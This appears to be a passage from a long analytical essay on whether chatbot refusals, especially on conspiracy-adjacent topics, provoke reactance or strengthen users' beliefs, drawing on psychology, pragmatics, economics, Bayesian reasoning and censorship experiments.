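Brehm thought that nobody could measure reactance directly, so for decades researchers inferred it from its supposed effects. As Reynolds-Tylus points out, this made it too easy to blame reactance whenever a message failed to persuade. In 2005 the communication researchers Dillard and Shen published a measure that is now standard. It works as follows:

1. People read a message and say how far they agree with four statements about a threat to their freedom, such as "The message tried to make a decision for me."
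2. They rate how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated the message made them, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal).
3. They write down whatever they were thinking as they read.
4. Coders split this text into separate thoughts, remove those that express feelings or have nothing to do with the message, and count the negative ones that remain.

Dillard and Shen studied reactance using messages about flossing and alcohol. They compared four models, which treated reactance as anger alone, negative thoughts alone, two separate reactions, or a blend of both. The blend fitted best, both in their data and in a later analysis of 20 studies with 4,942 people.

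The questions about freedom matter because people get angry at messages for many reasons, including bad grammar. A user who is annoyed that a refusal wasted her time is dissatisfied, but that isn't reactance unless she also feels that the chatbot restricted her. Satisfaction ratings, which Nahar and colleagues collected in their refusal experiment, can't distinguish the two. The reactance measure also doesn't cover belief in the topic itself, so researchers have to ask about that separately.

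*Polite But Boring?* reports an experiment in which 158 people played someone with a plan, such as eating fast food or taking a flight, and described the plan to a chatbot that then tried to correct them. Blunt corrections ("You should not eat...") led to more anger than polite ones (2.45 against 1.73 on a scale from 1 to 7) and a stronger sense of threatened freedom (2.75 against 2.00). But all these scores are below the scale's midpoint of 4, so even people who got the blunt version mostly disagreed that it had made them angry or restricted them. The plans weren't their own, so they may have cared less than they would in real life.

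Steindl and colleagues doubt that a blend of anger and negative thoughts describes reactance outside persuasion. They report experiments closer to a refusal, in which people imagined somebody stopping them from viewing a flat they might want to rent. Their heart rates rose immediately if the restriction seemed unjustified, and later if they heard a reason for it. Explaining a refusal might similarly delay reactance without preventing it, although a faster heartbeat is a crude sign of any particular feeling.

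### Which freedom a refusal threatens

Ruth, the invented user who asked about the Harlow Ridge fire, might believe she is free to ask about it, to know what happened, or to judge for herself who was responsible. A refusal affects each of these freedoms differently.

A refusal leaves the user's freedom to ask mostly intact, because she has already asked and can ask again unless the app ends the chat, as ChatGPT did when the name "David Mayer" came up. Her freedom to know is at more risk, but how much she minds should depend on her alternatives. She loses very little if a search engine gives her the same facts in ten seconds, but more if she thinks she can get a straight answer only from the chatbot.

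Ruth's freedom to judge for herself matters most for belief. An AI that says "I can't answer that" takes no position on the fire, so it puts no direct pressure on her opinion. Saying "I don't discuss conspiracy theories" does put pressure on it, because the AI is telling her what kind of claim this is and perhaps what kind of person believes it. Even the plain refusal could feel like pressure if she thinks it is meant to keep her from reaching a certain conclusion.

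Most of her possible responses don't require her to change her mind. She could rephrase the question, or she could insult the chatbot and think less of it, which may feel good but doesn't get her an answer. She could also look elsewhere, and then a lot depends on what she finds.

Reactance might also affect what Ruth notices while looking. The University of Erfurt's *New study on reactance in health communication* describes an experiment in which people read a message about healthy eating and then searched a grid of letters for words. The more the message had annoyed them, the more words about meat they found. But perhaps people who love meat are both more easily annoyed by such messages and quicker to spot words about meat. If the effect is real, an annoyed Ruth might be quicker to notice a headline about arson.

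A person whose question is refused could come to value the withheld claim more. People often rate an option as more attractive after losing access to it, and experiments have looked for a similar effect with censored messages. But wanting to hear a claim is different from believing it, and someone eager to read a banned book may still find it unconvincing.

Finally, Ruth could adopt the claim out of defiance, the only response that is itself a boomerang and also the least straightforward. Someone can defy a doctor by eating a burger, which takes no evidence, but most people can't decide to believe that a company set fire to a hillside. The students in Sensenig and Brehm's experiment changed their views on whether the government should fund church-run schools, which is partly a matter of preference. They also knew which side their partner had chosen, so they could move away from it. Ruth has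 to guess which side the chatbot is on. If she decides that it wants her to think the company is innocent, she can defy it by believing the company is guilty, but if she has no idea what it wants, she has no particular view to defy. Reactance therefore seems able to strengthen her belief in the claim only if she first infers what the chatbot wants.

People may also feel some reactance on someone else's behalf. Steindl and colleagues describe experiments in which people felt it after only watching or reading about a restriction on another person. Their heart rates rose after a delay, as if they first had to think about the restriction, and the feeling was stronger among people from cultures that put more weight on the group. This may help explain the reaction to screenshots of Meta AI's refusals, which reached far more people than had typed the question.

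### How much reactance changes minds

Two recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, estimate the size of the effects. Li and Shi (2025), in *Message effects on psychological reactance*, combined 33 studies from 2005 to 2024. Many compared forceful messages with gentler ones that left the choice to the reader. Li and Shi report their results as correlations, which range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

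Forceful language had a correlation of .20 with reactance overall. Reactance, in turn, went with less persuasion. The figure of −.23 for this second link applies only to anger, and the one for negative thoughts was weaker, at −.18. Multiplying the links gives a rough estimate of how much forceful language reduces persuasion by way of reactance:

| Part of reactance | Forceful language to reactance | Reactance to persuasion | Product |
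|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | .21 | −.23 | −.05 |
| Negative thoughts | .17 | −.18 | −.03 |

These are very small numbers. With groups of equal size, a correlation of −.05 is a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. That is about two points on a 0–100 belief scale with a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the experiments by Costello and colleagues. An experiment would need roughly 1,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Adding the two products would give −.08, but this would count part of the effect twice because anger and negative thoughts tend to occur together.

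Some of the calculation's assumptions are doubtful. It treats both links as causal, which is reasonable for the link from language to reactance because experimenters can randomly assign who reads which message. But they can't randomly assign how angry people get, and someone who already thinks flossing is pointless will probably be both more irritated by a message about it and less persuaded, even if the irritation has no effect. So the true effect of reactance could well be weaker than −.23. It could also be stronger if people report their anger inaccurately, since noisy measurements weaken correlations.

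The product also leaves out every other way forceful language could work. It may be clearer or make a danger seem more serious, and so persuade some readers even as it annoys them. The calculation also assumes that it makes sense to multiply two averages from partly different sets of studies. *Words that trigger* (Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants and found considerable variation between studies, some of it related to age, gender and how researchers recruited people. So an average effect of two points could reflect no effect on most people and a large one on a few.

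The two meta-analyses otherwise have similar results. Petrova (2026) recounts in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* that forceful language was associated with a feeling of threatened freedom, and that feeling with reactance. Reactance had a consistent but weak association with less persuasion. Whether a study measured anger or negative thoughts made no clear difference, and messages with more forceful features, such as "must" or exclamation marks, did not produce a stronger sense of threat. The meta-analyses probably share many studies, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

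### Resistance and boomerangs

Both meta-analyses found that reactance correlates with less persuasion. This doesn't show a boomerang effect, in which people do the opposite of what they are told, though commentators sometimes claim that it does. Hong Kong Baptist University's *Ditch the directives*, a news item about Li and Shi's work, says that forceful language "actively triggers" a boomerang effect. Suppose a gentle message raises people's intention to exercise by 6 points and a forceful one raises it by 4. Reactance may explain the forceful message's smaller effect, but both groups still intend to exercise more than before. The forceful message would have a boomerang effect only if it left people less willing to exercise than those who had read nothing.

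This distinction matters in the debate over climate messages. Several experiments tested how people respond to being told that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. Some found that the message provoked reactance among Republicans, raising the worry that it might harden their views, while other researchers disputed that there was any real reactance. In *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) pooled 20 American experiments with 19,200 participants to test whether the messages changed attitudes, but did not measure reactance.

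On average, the messages moved people slightly towards accepting climate change and supporting action on it, by 0.09 standard deviations. The estimate was 0.06 for conservatives, with a margin of error from almost zero to 0.13, and 0.11 for liberals. The difference between the two groups could be chance. If conservatives did feel reactance, it at most weakened the messages' effect. Twenty experiments are too few to detect small differences between political groups, and an average can hide situations in which a message backfires. But a common or large backfire effect among conservatives would be hard to reconcile with these results.

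One of the earlier experiments reported that reactance to the message reduced support for climate policy among sceptical Republicans and independents. As Rode and colleagues note, this doesn't show whether the message reduced their support overall. A message can lower people's support by annoying them and raise it more by informing them. The −.05 in the calculation above has the same limitation.

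### Why advice is an imperfect guide to refusals

A climate message contains information that can outweigh the annoyance it causes. Sensenig and Brehm similarly explained in 1968 why most attempts at influence don't boomerang: the message may contain good arguments, the speaker may be an expert, or people may not care much about the issue. A direct refusal contains no arguments, so if it provokes reactance, nothing in the reply counteracts it. The lack of a boomerang in the climate studies is therefore less reassuring about refusals than it looks.

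However, a refusal may provoke less reactance than advice that openly recommends something, because a refusal on its own gives an annoyed reader no recommendation to reject. Ruth may just shrug and move on.

People usually get health messages without asking for them, while someone whom a chatbot refuses has just asked for the information. That could make the freedom to get it more important to her and the refusal more annoying. But she may have asked out of idle curiosity, as chatbot users probably often do. Steindl and colleagues list as an open question whether blocking something people want feels different from pushing an alternative on them, and a chatbot that refuses and then redirects does a bit of both.

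Most studies of health advice also measure attitudes or intentions, not whether people believe a factual claim. The two-point estimate is best treated as a guess at the size of the reactance effect if refusals work like bossy advice. It could be too low for a refusal that people experience as a total block on something important, and too high for one they hardly notice.

### Whether it matters that an AI is involved

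People might also resent a restriction more when a machine imposes it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the nearest evidence, from a survey of 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Participants named a political issue they cared about, then read about a campaign that took a different position from theirs and wanted to contact them. The contact was described as coming from either a human or an AI chatbot, and as aiming either to inform or to persuade them. Participants then rated, among other things, how much this threatened their freedom, using a 7-point scale.

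| Change in the description | Rise in felt threat, US | Rise in felt threat, UK |
|---|---|---|
| AI instead of a human | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Persuading instead of informing | 0.87 | 0.79 |

People saw AI outreach as a greater threat to their freedom, but the aim of the contact mattered about three to five times as much. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected the combination of AI and persuasion to be especially threatening, since a machine that tries to change minds might seem manipulative in a way that a person doesn't. They found no sign of this in either country. In the United States, AI increased the sense of threat more among people who already saw it as risky. The same pattern was too weak to be clear in the United Kingdom.

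The use of AI had larger effects on other ratings. It made people find the outreach about half a point less acceptable and lowered their opinion of the organisation behind it by a similar amount. It also made them agree more strongly that campaigns shouldn't operate this way, and it affected this rating more than the intention to persuade did. People can evidently disapprove of a company's use of AI without feeling that it restricts them much, and a survey about refusals could easily confuse disapproval with feeling restricted.

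Participants in this experiment imagined that a campaign would contact them, which is more intrusive than a chatbot they have chosen to open. They didn't talk to a chatbot or ask a question that went unanswered. The experiment measured how they judged the outreach and whether they would take part, but not whether they changed their minds about the issue.

It is also unclear whether a more humanlike chatbot would provoke more reactance. Steindl and colleagues describe studies in which advice about saving energy felt more threatening when it came with a film clip of a robot than as text alone. But according to Hong Kong Baptist University, Li and Shi found that text-only messages provoked more reactance than richer formats such as video. Chatbots often reply only in text but converse much as a person would, so neither comparison fully applies to them.

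If the result about persuasion carries over to refusals, the purpose people see in a refusal should matter more than whether it comes from a machine. A user would then feel little threat to her freedom if she thought the chatbot just didn't know about the fire, but much more if she read the same words as an attempt to steer her opinion.

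## Silence taken as evidence

A refusal can also strengthen a user's belief without annoying them. Chatbots answer questions about tax law, medieval poetry and blocked sinks, so a user who gets "I can't answer that" may wonder what is different about this question. One possible explanation is that somebody is suppressing the answer. Whether this inference is sensible depends mostly on why the chatbot refused.

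### What an uncooperative reply implies

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) assumes that people in a conversation are cooperating. They expect each other to give as much information as the conversation needs, to have evidence for it, and to be relevant and clear. When a reply falls short of these expectations, the listener looks for an explanation that would make it cooperative.

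In one of Grice's examples, a teacher writes a reference for a student who has applied for a philosophy job. The teacher praises only the student's English and regular attendance at tutorials. The reader can rule out ignorance, because the teacher taught the student, and unwillingness to help, because the teacher didn't have to write at all. So the teacher must think the student is no good at philosophy and not want to put it in writing. People who compared Meta AI's replies about the Trump shooting and the Harris campaign could rule out ignorance in much the same way.

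Grice says that a speaker "opts out" if he makes it plain that he won't cooperate, for instance by saying that his lips are sealed. Most chatbot refusals do this, but the letter doesn't. The letter has a hidden meaning only because its reader assumes that the teacher is still trying to be informative. Nobody can assume that about a speaker who has opted out, so in Grice's sense an open refusal to discuss the Harlow Ridge fire implies nothing about the fire. Ruth can still wonder why the chatbot opted out, but any conclusion she draws is her own, as it would be if she drew it from a person's blush.

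Li and colleagues classed 90% of the refusals they collected as explicit. In the other 10%, the user had to work out that the model was declining, and these replies are closer to Grice's reference letter. If Ruth asks about arson and gets only a general list of causes that includes power lines, she may wonder whether that is a hint. Changing the subject can also carry meaning. In another of Grice's examples, a guest at a tea party calls somebody an old bag, and after an appalled silence another guest remarks on the lovely weather. Everyone understands that the first remark was out of bounds.

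A chat window makes such evasions easier to spot, though a user might still miss them. Todd Rogers found that viewers detected even subtle dodges when the text of the question stayed on the screen, according to Harvard Magazine's *Todd Rogers studies how people dodge questions without being detected* (2012). In a chat, the question also stays on the screen, and the user wrote it herself.

Grice also points out that several explanations may fit the same reply, and that the list may be open-ended. Some of these explanations don't involve a cover-up. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports interviews about using chatbots for mental health support. People whose requests the chatbot refused felt that it had misjudged them as a risk, and some felt insulted or watched. A user who asks about a conspiracy theory could likewise conclude that the chatbot takes her for a crank, which may hurt but gives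 her no reason to believe the theory.

### Why silence can be bad news

Economists have a more exact account of what silence reveals. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that buyers should assume the worst about a seller who withholds information. Suppose, for example, that every restaurant in a town has a hygiene grade from 1 to 5, all five grades are equally common, and each restaurant can choose whether to display its grade.

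1. If customers assume that a restaurant with no sign is average, a 3, then restaurants with a 4 or a 5 gain by putting up a sign.
2. The restaurants without signs are now the 1s, 2s and 3s. Their average is 2, so the 3s gain by putting up a sign as well.
3. That leaves the 1s and 2s, with an average of 1.5, so the 2s put up signs.
4. Only the 1s have no reason to put up a sign, and customers can safely treat a missing sign as the worst grade.

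The argument depends on strong assumptions. Customers must know that every restaurant has a grade, signs must be free and truthful, and every restaurant must want to look clean. Suppose instead that inspectors have never visited half of the restaurants, which are just as clean on average but have no grade to display. A missing sign is then much weaker evidence that a restaurant is dirty. The restaurants without signs average about 2.6, so a restaurant with a grade of 2 does better by not displaying it.

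A chatbot that won't discuss the Harlow Ridge fire usually has nothing to reveal, like a restaurant that hasn't been inspected. Its maker may also want it to stay silent, whatever the truth is, to avoid factual errors and defamation suits. The full argument applies only if Ruth thinks the maker wants the power company to look innocent and would produce proof of its innocence if there were any. Those are big assumptions, but someone who thinks that big companies protect each other already accepts most of them.

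People also seem to read less into silence than they should in theory. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a simple game in which one player had private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players mostly revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the others were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A column on VoxEU, an economics site, therefore calls for policymakers to help customers "understand the sound of silence". Chatbot users may never learn whether a refused claim was true, so they rarely get such feedback, and many could well underreact to refusals too.

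### How people judge someone who won't answer

People think badly of those who openly withhold an answer. John, Barasz and Norton ran seven experiments on this for *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (2016). The Los Angeles Times' *On job applications and dating websites, it's better to reveal* (2016) describes the first, in which 126 people chose between two potential dates based on a questionnaire about things like failing to tell a partner about a sexually transmitted disease. One candidate had answered "frequently" and the other had ticked "Choose not to answer". 64% chose the candidate who had answered "frequently", even though the other could at worst have been equally bad.

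Two follow-up experiments added a candidate who had apparently answered everything but had some answers missing because of a computer glitch. Participants were most interested in the candidate who revealed everything and least interested in the one who chose to hide something. So people objected to the choice to withhold, not just to having less information. By that logic, a refusal that looks like a malfunction should arouse less suspicion than one that looks like a decision. However, people blamed the Rothschilds for the "David Mayer" error even though it looked a lot like a malfunction.

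Another of these experiments comes closer to separating trust from belief. Participants chose between two job candidates, one who admitted to getting an F on a final exam and one who declined to give their lowest grade. 89% hired the candidate with the F, even though they guessed that the other candidate's grade was higher. An F is the lowest grade, however, so they could hardly have guessed lower. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* explains the harsh judgements as a loss of trust. If refusals have the same effect, users may trust a chatbot less after one without becoming any more convinced of the claim.

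Silence can still change what people believe about the hidden fact. In Wharton Executive Education's *The Art of Deflection* (2020), the negotiation researcher Maurice Schweitzer remarks that a job applicant who won't say what other offers she has probably doesn't have any. This is a sound guess because she knows the answer and would gain by revealing good news, as a restaurant with a high grade would. Openly declining to answer also lowers trust and liking. Bitterly and Schweitzer (2017), in *The Economic and Interpersonal Consequences of Deflecting Direct Questions*, report that answering with another question reduces these effects. It works because the other person feels bound by the norm of answering direct questions, even though the speaker has just broken it.

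In all these experiments, people kept quiet about themselves or their own interests. A chatbot that refuses to discuss a fire isn't withholding information about itself, so users may judge it less harshly, or may suspect the company behind it instead.

### Secrecy as a sign of quality

Secrecy can also make information seem better than it is. In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) report three experiments on this, all about American foreign policy. In the first, people making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave more weight to secret information than to public information.

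Researchers describe two of their experiments in the New York Times article *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*. In the first, participants read two real government papers from 1995 that took opposite sides on whether the United States should stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The researchers told them that one paper, chosen at random, had once been classified and that the other had always been public. Most participants thought the "classified" paper was more accurate and better reasoned. In the second experiment, everyone read the same 1978 memo about selling jets to Taiwan. Those who thought it had been secret found it more useful and accurate, and judged the government's decisions wiser.

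These participants had a document in front of them, while a refused user has only a refusal, so the experiments don't show that a refusal makes a claim more believable by making it look secret. The participants may also have assumed, reasonably, that governments classify their best intelligence. The effect seems more likely to matter later, though the experiments didn't test this. If Ruth finds a "leaked" memo on a forum, the earlier refusal might persuade her that this is what the chatbot was hiding, and she might then take the memo too seriously.

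### How far a refusal should move a belief

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. In an invented example, a user thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true. She expects the chatbot to refuse to discuss it 60% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false. Out of 1,000 such claims, 100 would be true and 900 false. The chatbot would refuse to discuss 60 of the true ones and 270 of the false ones. After a refusal, she should therefore put the chance that the claim is true at 60 out of 330, or about 18%.

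The number that matters here is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. In this case it is 60/30, or 2. Multiplying her starting odds of 1 to 9 by this ratio gives 2 to 9, which is again about 18%. Other assumptions about the chatbot give different results:

| What the user assumes | Refusals if true | Refusals if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a refusal |
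|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot refuses true claims more often | 60% | 30% | 2 | 18% |
| It gave a credible reason that also covers false claims | 60% | 55% | 1.09 | 11% |
| It refuses the whole topic equally often | 60% | 60% | 1 | 10% |
| It mainly refuses false rumours | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 5% |

The user's belief rises only if she thinks refusals are more common for true claims than for false ones. The chatbot's overall refusal rate doesn't matter if it refuses equally often for both. The last row is closest to the usual rationale for refusing to discuss conspiracy theories, which is to avoid spreading falsehoods. A user who accepted that rationale should become less convinced of the claim.

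Giving a reason for a refusal helps if it persuades the user that the chatbot would also have refused to discuss a false claim. "I don't discuss the cause of any fire while investigators are still working" could do this, but people don't find all reasons equally acceptable. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* describes a survey experiment in which governments gave various justifications for negotiating in secret. People generally disliked the secrecy, but they objected less if it protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely, and more if the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. The experiment tested whether people thought secrecy was legitimate, not what they inferred from it, but a reason that sounds like protecting somebody's reputation probably won't reassure a suspicious user.

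The effect of a refusal also depends on what the person already believes. With a likelihood ratio of 2, someone at 1% moves only to 2%, while Ruth, who began at 30%, would move to 46%. The same refusal could therefore be nearly harmless for someone who finds the claim absurd but considerably strengthen the belief of someone who is undecided.

### Why rare refusals are more suspicious

A selective chatbot gives its users more reason for suspicion than one that refuses all the time. Suppose that a user expects some share of refusals for innocent reasons, whether or not a claim is true. She also suspects that, of the true claims the chatbot would otherwise discuss, the company suppresses 30%, and that it suppresses no false ones. If *b* is the rate of innocent refusals and *s* is the share of true claims that the company suppresses, the likelihood ratio is (*b* + (1 − *b*)*s*) / *b*. Starting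 again from 10%, this gives:

| Innocent refusals | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.03 | 10% |
| 30% | 1.7 | 16% |
| 5% | 6.7 | 43% |

Her opinion of the company is the same in every row. One more refusal barely changes her belief if the chatbot already refuses almost everything on the subject, but the same refusal raises it to 43% if the chatbot normally answers. This is why the selective refusals in audits of political questions are a problem, and why it hurt Meta that its assistant was willing to talk about Harris.

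A company that removes most of its unnecessary refusals could also make the remaining ones look worse. This is a weak argument for refusing more often, because far fewer people would see a refusal at all.

The 43% figure is based on the assumption that the company would know if the claim were true. For a wildfire or most other events in the news, a chatbot's maker probably has no inside knowledge. If the user thinks there is a one in ten chance that the company would know, the suppressed share drops from 30% to 3%, and even in the last row her belief rises only to 15%. People are likely to forget to ask whether the company would know, because it is easy to think of "they" as one group that both knows the truth and controls the chatbot.

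### Whether filtering weakens the remaining evidence

A refusal might also weaken the evidence against a claim. Some philosophers worry that social media moderation does this. Most people can't check whether a drug works against a new virus, so they rely on what experts seem to agree on. Agreement is good evidence because experts who found a problem would normally speak up. If moderators remove the posts of dissenting experts, people will see agreement whether or not the dissenters have a point, so it should persuade them less. This holds even if the moderators haven't removed anything true, as long as they realistically might, because an outsider can't tell real agreement from manufactured agreement.

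Some invented numbers show how large the loss could be. Suppose that, without moderation, experts would appear almost unanimous 80% of the time if the drug is useless and 5% of the time if it works. Seeing them agree should then raise an undecided person's confidence that the drug is useless from 50% to 94%. If moderators may be hiding dissent, the figures might be 90% and 45%, and the same person's confidence should rise only to 67%.

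Something similar could happen with a chatbot. After a refusal, Ruth knows that something limits what the chatbot will tell her about the fire. If it later says that no evidence points to arson, she can reasonably wonder whether it would have said anything else. A chatbot that is allowed to deny arson but not confirm it would give that answer either way, so the answer shouldn't change her mind. The refusal has then made her belief harder to weaken, even though it didn't strengthen it. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, however, refusals didn't change how accurate the other answers seemed, which suggests that users may not react this way, at least on uncontroversial questions.

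One reply is that filtering can be justified. A parent who keeps unreliable people away from her child may well leave the child with more accurate beliefs, and moderation can do the same for adults if it removes much more falsehood than truth. This is compatible with the philosophical argument, since people still have to weigh the drawback it describes against the benefit of fewer falsehoods. But adults may have less reason to trust a technology company's judgement than a child has to trust a parent's, and they usually can't see what the company removed.

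Companies could also disclose their rules. If a company announces that its chatbot won't discuss any shooting for the first three days, users can see that a refusal on the second day isn't evidence for or against a particular rumour. Disclosure helps less with the missing evidence, because people who know that a company has hidden some dissent still can't tell whether the dissenters were right. It also works only on people who believe it, and the most suspicious users are the least likely to believe it.

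A sensible user should expect ordinary chatbots to have rules about whole topics. No company can check every rumour and suppress only the true ones. Blocking a topic such as elections, as Google seems to have done with Gemini, is much easier, and such a rule blocks true and false claims alike. A refusal is then about as likely whether the claim is true or false (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so it is little evidence either way.

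This reply is weaker if someone restricted the topic because the truth about it is damaging, as governments sometimes do. Users also usually see only their own question, so they can't tell what else the rule covers.

### When the inference is reasonable

Suppose Ruth asks the power company's own customer service chatbot whether the company inspected the line before the fire, and it refuses to answer. The company knows whether it inspected the line, a "yes" would help its reputation, and it could easily program the chatbot to say so. Ruth would be right to become more suspicious, but she shouldn't become certain, because lawyers often advise companies to say nothing about a possible lawsuit whether or not they are at fault.

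With a general-purpose chatbot, Ruth has better grounds for believing that somebody restricts the topic than for believing in the arson. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* treats censorship as a kind of refusal distinguished by its motive, which users can't observe directly. Ruth could learn something by asking the same question about a fire that people blame on campers. If the chatbot refuses again, a general rule about fires is the likely explanation. If it answers, she has some reason to think that it treats power companies differently. But the difference could come from fear of a defamation suit, and a chatbot company has the most reason to fear a suit over accusations that are false.

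Ruth's friend could also go wrong by counting the same evidence several times. If she starts at 10%, asks the same question five times and doubles her odds after each refusal, she ends up at 78%. But if one rule caused all five refusals, the last four add no evidence. The same problem arises if she tries several chatbots whose makers all avoid the topic for the same legal reasons.

One way to check whether someone is treating a refusal as evidence is to ask whether an ordinary answer would make them believe the claim less. If a refusal would raise the friend's belief from 10% to 18%, an ordinary answer should lower it, because she expects the chatbot to answer more often when a claim is false. With the figures from the first example, her belief should fall to about 6%. If she would take a refusal as proof of a cover-up and a denial as part of the same cover-up, no reply could have counted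 against the claim, so the refusal isn't evidence for it either.

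## Conspiracy beliefs and the experience of censorship

Ruth's friend would take a refusal as proof of a cover-up and a denial as part of it, a mistake that conspiracy theories encourage. Silence is what one would expect if powerful people were hiding something, but that doesn't necessarily make it evidence that they are. Only a few experiments have measured what happens to people's opinions when they learn that someone has suppressed a message, and the classic ones are about fifty years old.

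### How a theory absorbs a refusal

Suppose the friend believes that the power company started the Harlow Ridge fire and has since pressed officials, newspapers and technology companies to keep quiet. Her belief in the cover-up, unlike her belief in the crime itself, gives her a reason to expect a chatbot to avoid the subject. So when the chatbot says "I can't answer that", she can feel that she predicted it. A routine company rule about accusations would lead to the same reply, but people rarely look for that kind of explanation.

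In *Of Conspiracy Theories*, Keeley (1999) says that supporters of conspiracy theories treat evidence against a theory as evidence for it. Keeley calls this one of the most curious features of such theories and knew of no other kind of theory whose supporters do it. The more evidence the authorities produce for their account, the more a believer comments on how badly "They" must want everyone to accept it.

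Keeley also points out that conspiracy theories rely heavily on errant data, which are facts that the official account contradicts or leaves unexplained. A chatbot's refusal to discuss the fire is an easy example. Investigators who trace the fire to a fallen power line have no reason to explain the refusal, while the friend's theory explains it immediately. Their report leaves many other facts unexplained too, but people don't think those facts are connected to the fire. Keeley notes that errant data can be useful, since scientists have often started from an odd result and ended up with a better theory.

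Conspiracy beliefs can be widespread. *Conspiracy Theories* (Sunstein and Vermeule, 2009) cites a 2004 poll in which 49% of New York City residents said that US officials knew in advance of attacks planned for around 11 September 2001 and consciously failed to act. The paper describes such theories as self-sealing, meaning that attempts to dispel them tend to fail and believers may even treat the attempt as further proof.

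Sunstein and Vermeule attribute conspiracy beliefs partly to a "crippled epistemology". Someone who hears from only a few slanted sources can arrive at a conspiracy theory by reasoning sensibly from what they have heard. If that is right, a refusal may do harm even if it adds nothing to the theory, because it leaves the person with the same few sources.

They also discuss whether a government should rebut a conspiracy theory or ignore it. A government can ignore one fairly easily, since it says nothing about thousands of rumours every day and nobody notices. A chatbot can't ignore a theory unnoticed, because the user has asked about it and is looking at the reply.

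Sunstein and Vermeule's preferred response is "cognitive infiltration" of extremist groups, in which government agents or their allies would join the groups and raise doubts from within. This infiltration would itself be a conspiracy that members could discover. Coady (2018), in *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories*, objects to their whole argument, saying that it shifts between different meanings of "conspiracy theory". Coady thinks the confusion reflects a widespread assumption that conspiracy theories tend to be false, unjustified and harmful.

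Some conspiracy theories are true, and the people behind real conspiracies hide evidence. Richard Nixon tried to divert the Watergate investigation, and Oliver North did the same in the Iran-Contra affair, in which US officials secretly sold arms to Iran. Anyone who dropped a theory as soon as the available evidence went against it would have dropped the correct theories about both. Keeley therefore thinks it is reasonable to require that evidence could refute a theory in natural science, where nothing is trying to mislead the investigator, but less reasonable where powerful people might be trying to do so.

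The friend's theory can explain a refusal, and that alone doesn't make her wrong, but the explanation requires her to distrust more people and institutions. Keeley's main worry about long-lived conspiracy theories is that this distrust keeps growing. If one chatbot refuses to discuss the fire, she has to add its maker to the plot, and if a rival's chatbot refuses too, she has to add the rival. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that any one technology company would help with the cover-up, and that each company decides independently. The chance that all five of the largest would help is then only 33%. She could avoid adding companies to the plot by accepting that chatbots refuse for ordinary reasons and still believing in the arson, but then the refusals would no longer support her belief.

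It also matters whether belief in the theory grows stronger or is only protected from evidence. In principle, a theory that fits refusals and denials equally well gains no support from either, but people may still feel more certain each time they explain something away. An experiment on committed believers could easily find no increase in certainty, because someone who already rates a claim at 95 out of 100 can rise by only five points.

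### Distrust and exclusion

Whether people suspect a cover-up probably depends on how much they trust the institutions involved. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* lists trust in institutions among the criteria for judging a conspiracy theory. This criterion is sensible because a theory that requires hospitals and newspapers to lie is more plausible where they often do. But distrust could also make refusals matter less, since people who expect a technology company to hide things may not ask its chatbot.

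Being shut out may also make people more receptive to conspiracy theories in general. In *The Dark Side of Meaning-Making*, Graeupner and Coman (2017) had Princeton students write about themselves for other participants to read. They then told some students, at random, that the others had not chosen to work with them. These students agreed more with conspiratorial statements, such as that drug companies withhold cures for financial reasons. Graeupner and Coman think rejection sets off a search for meaning, which conspiracy theories can satisfy. In *Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Following Ostracism*, Poon, Chen and Wong (2020) also found that excluded people believed more in conspiracy theories. They attribute this to feelings of vulnerability, and found that the effect weakened if people first reflected on values important to them.

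A machine can make people feel excluded, at least briefly. In *How Low Can You Go?*, Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004) had people play an on-screen game of catch in which the other players stopped throwing them the ball. The excluded participants reported a weaker sense of belonging and control, even when they knew a computer ran the other players.

Still, a refusal is a weak kind of exclusion. The chatbot rejects a question rather than the person asking it, and usually answers the next one, and the user doesn't watch others being included. The effect might be stronger for lonely people who use a chatbot for company, or when the refusal implies something about the user, as it did for the people in *Beyond the Single Turn* who felt that a chatbot had misjudged them as a risk. The exclusion experiments also measured belief in various conspiracy theories, not in a claim that someone had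 just refused to discuss. If refusals have a similar effect, it might appear as a slight increase in general suspicion, which a test of one claim could miss.

### Experiments with banned speeches

In 1971 the psychologist Ashmore and two colleagues told students that the dean had censored a speech they were about to hear in favour of some position. The students moved towards that position, whether or not they had agreed with it beforehand. Worchel, Arnold and Baker (1975) recount this experiment in *The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change* and offer two explanations. One is reactance, since the ban threatened the students' freedom to hear the speech and to hold its view. The other comes from balance theory, which holds that people like to agree with those they like and disagree with those they don't. Students who disliked the dean might have moved towards the speech's position simply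 to disagree with him.

Worchel and Arnold compared these explanations in 1973 by making the censor either a group that students liked or one they disliked. Students moved towards the banned position in both cases, which favours the reactance explanation. But in another part, the experimenter said he would ignore the ban and play the speech anyway. Students who liked the censor then moved away from the speech's position, and those who disliked the censor moved towards it.

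That second result may be more relevant to chatbots than the first. A user who is refused can still use a search engine, so she loses little freedom, and the refusal's effect on her beliefs may depend mostly on her opinion of the company that made the chatbot. If so, a refusal could even lower belief among people who trust that company.

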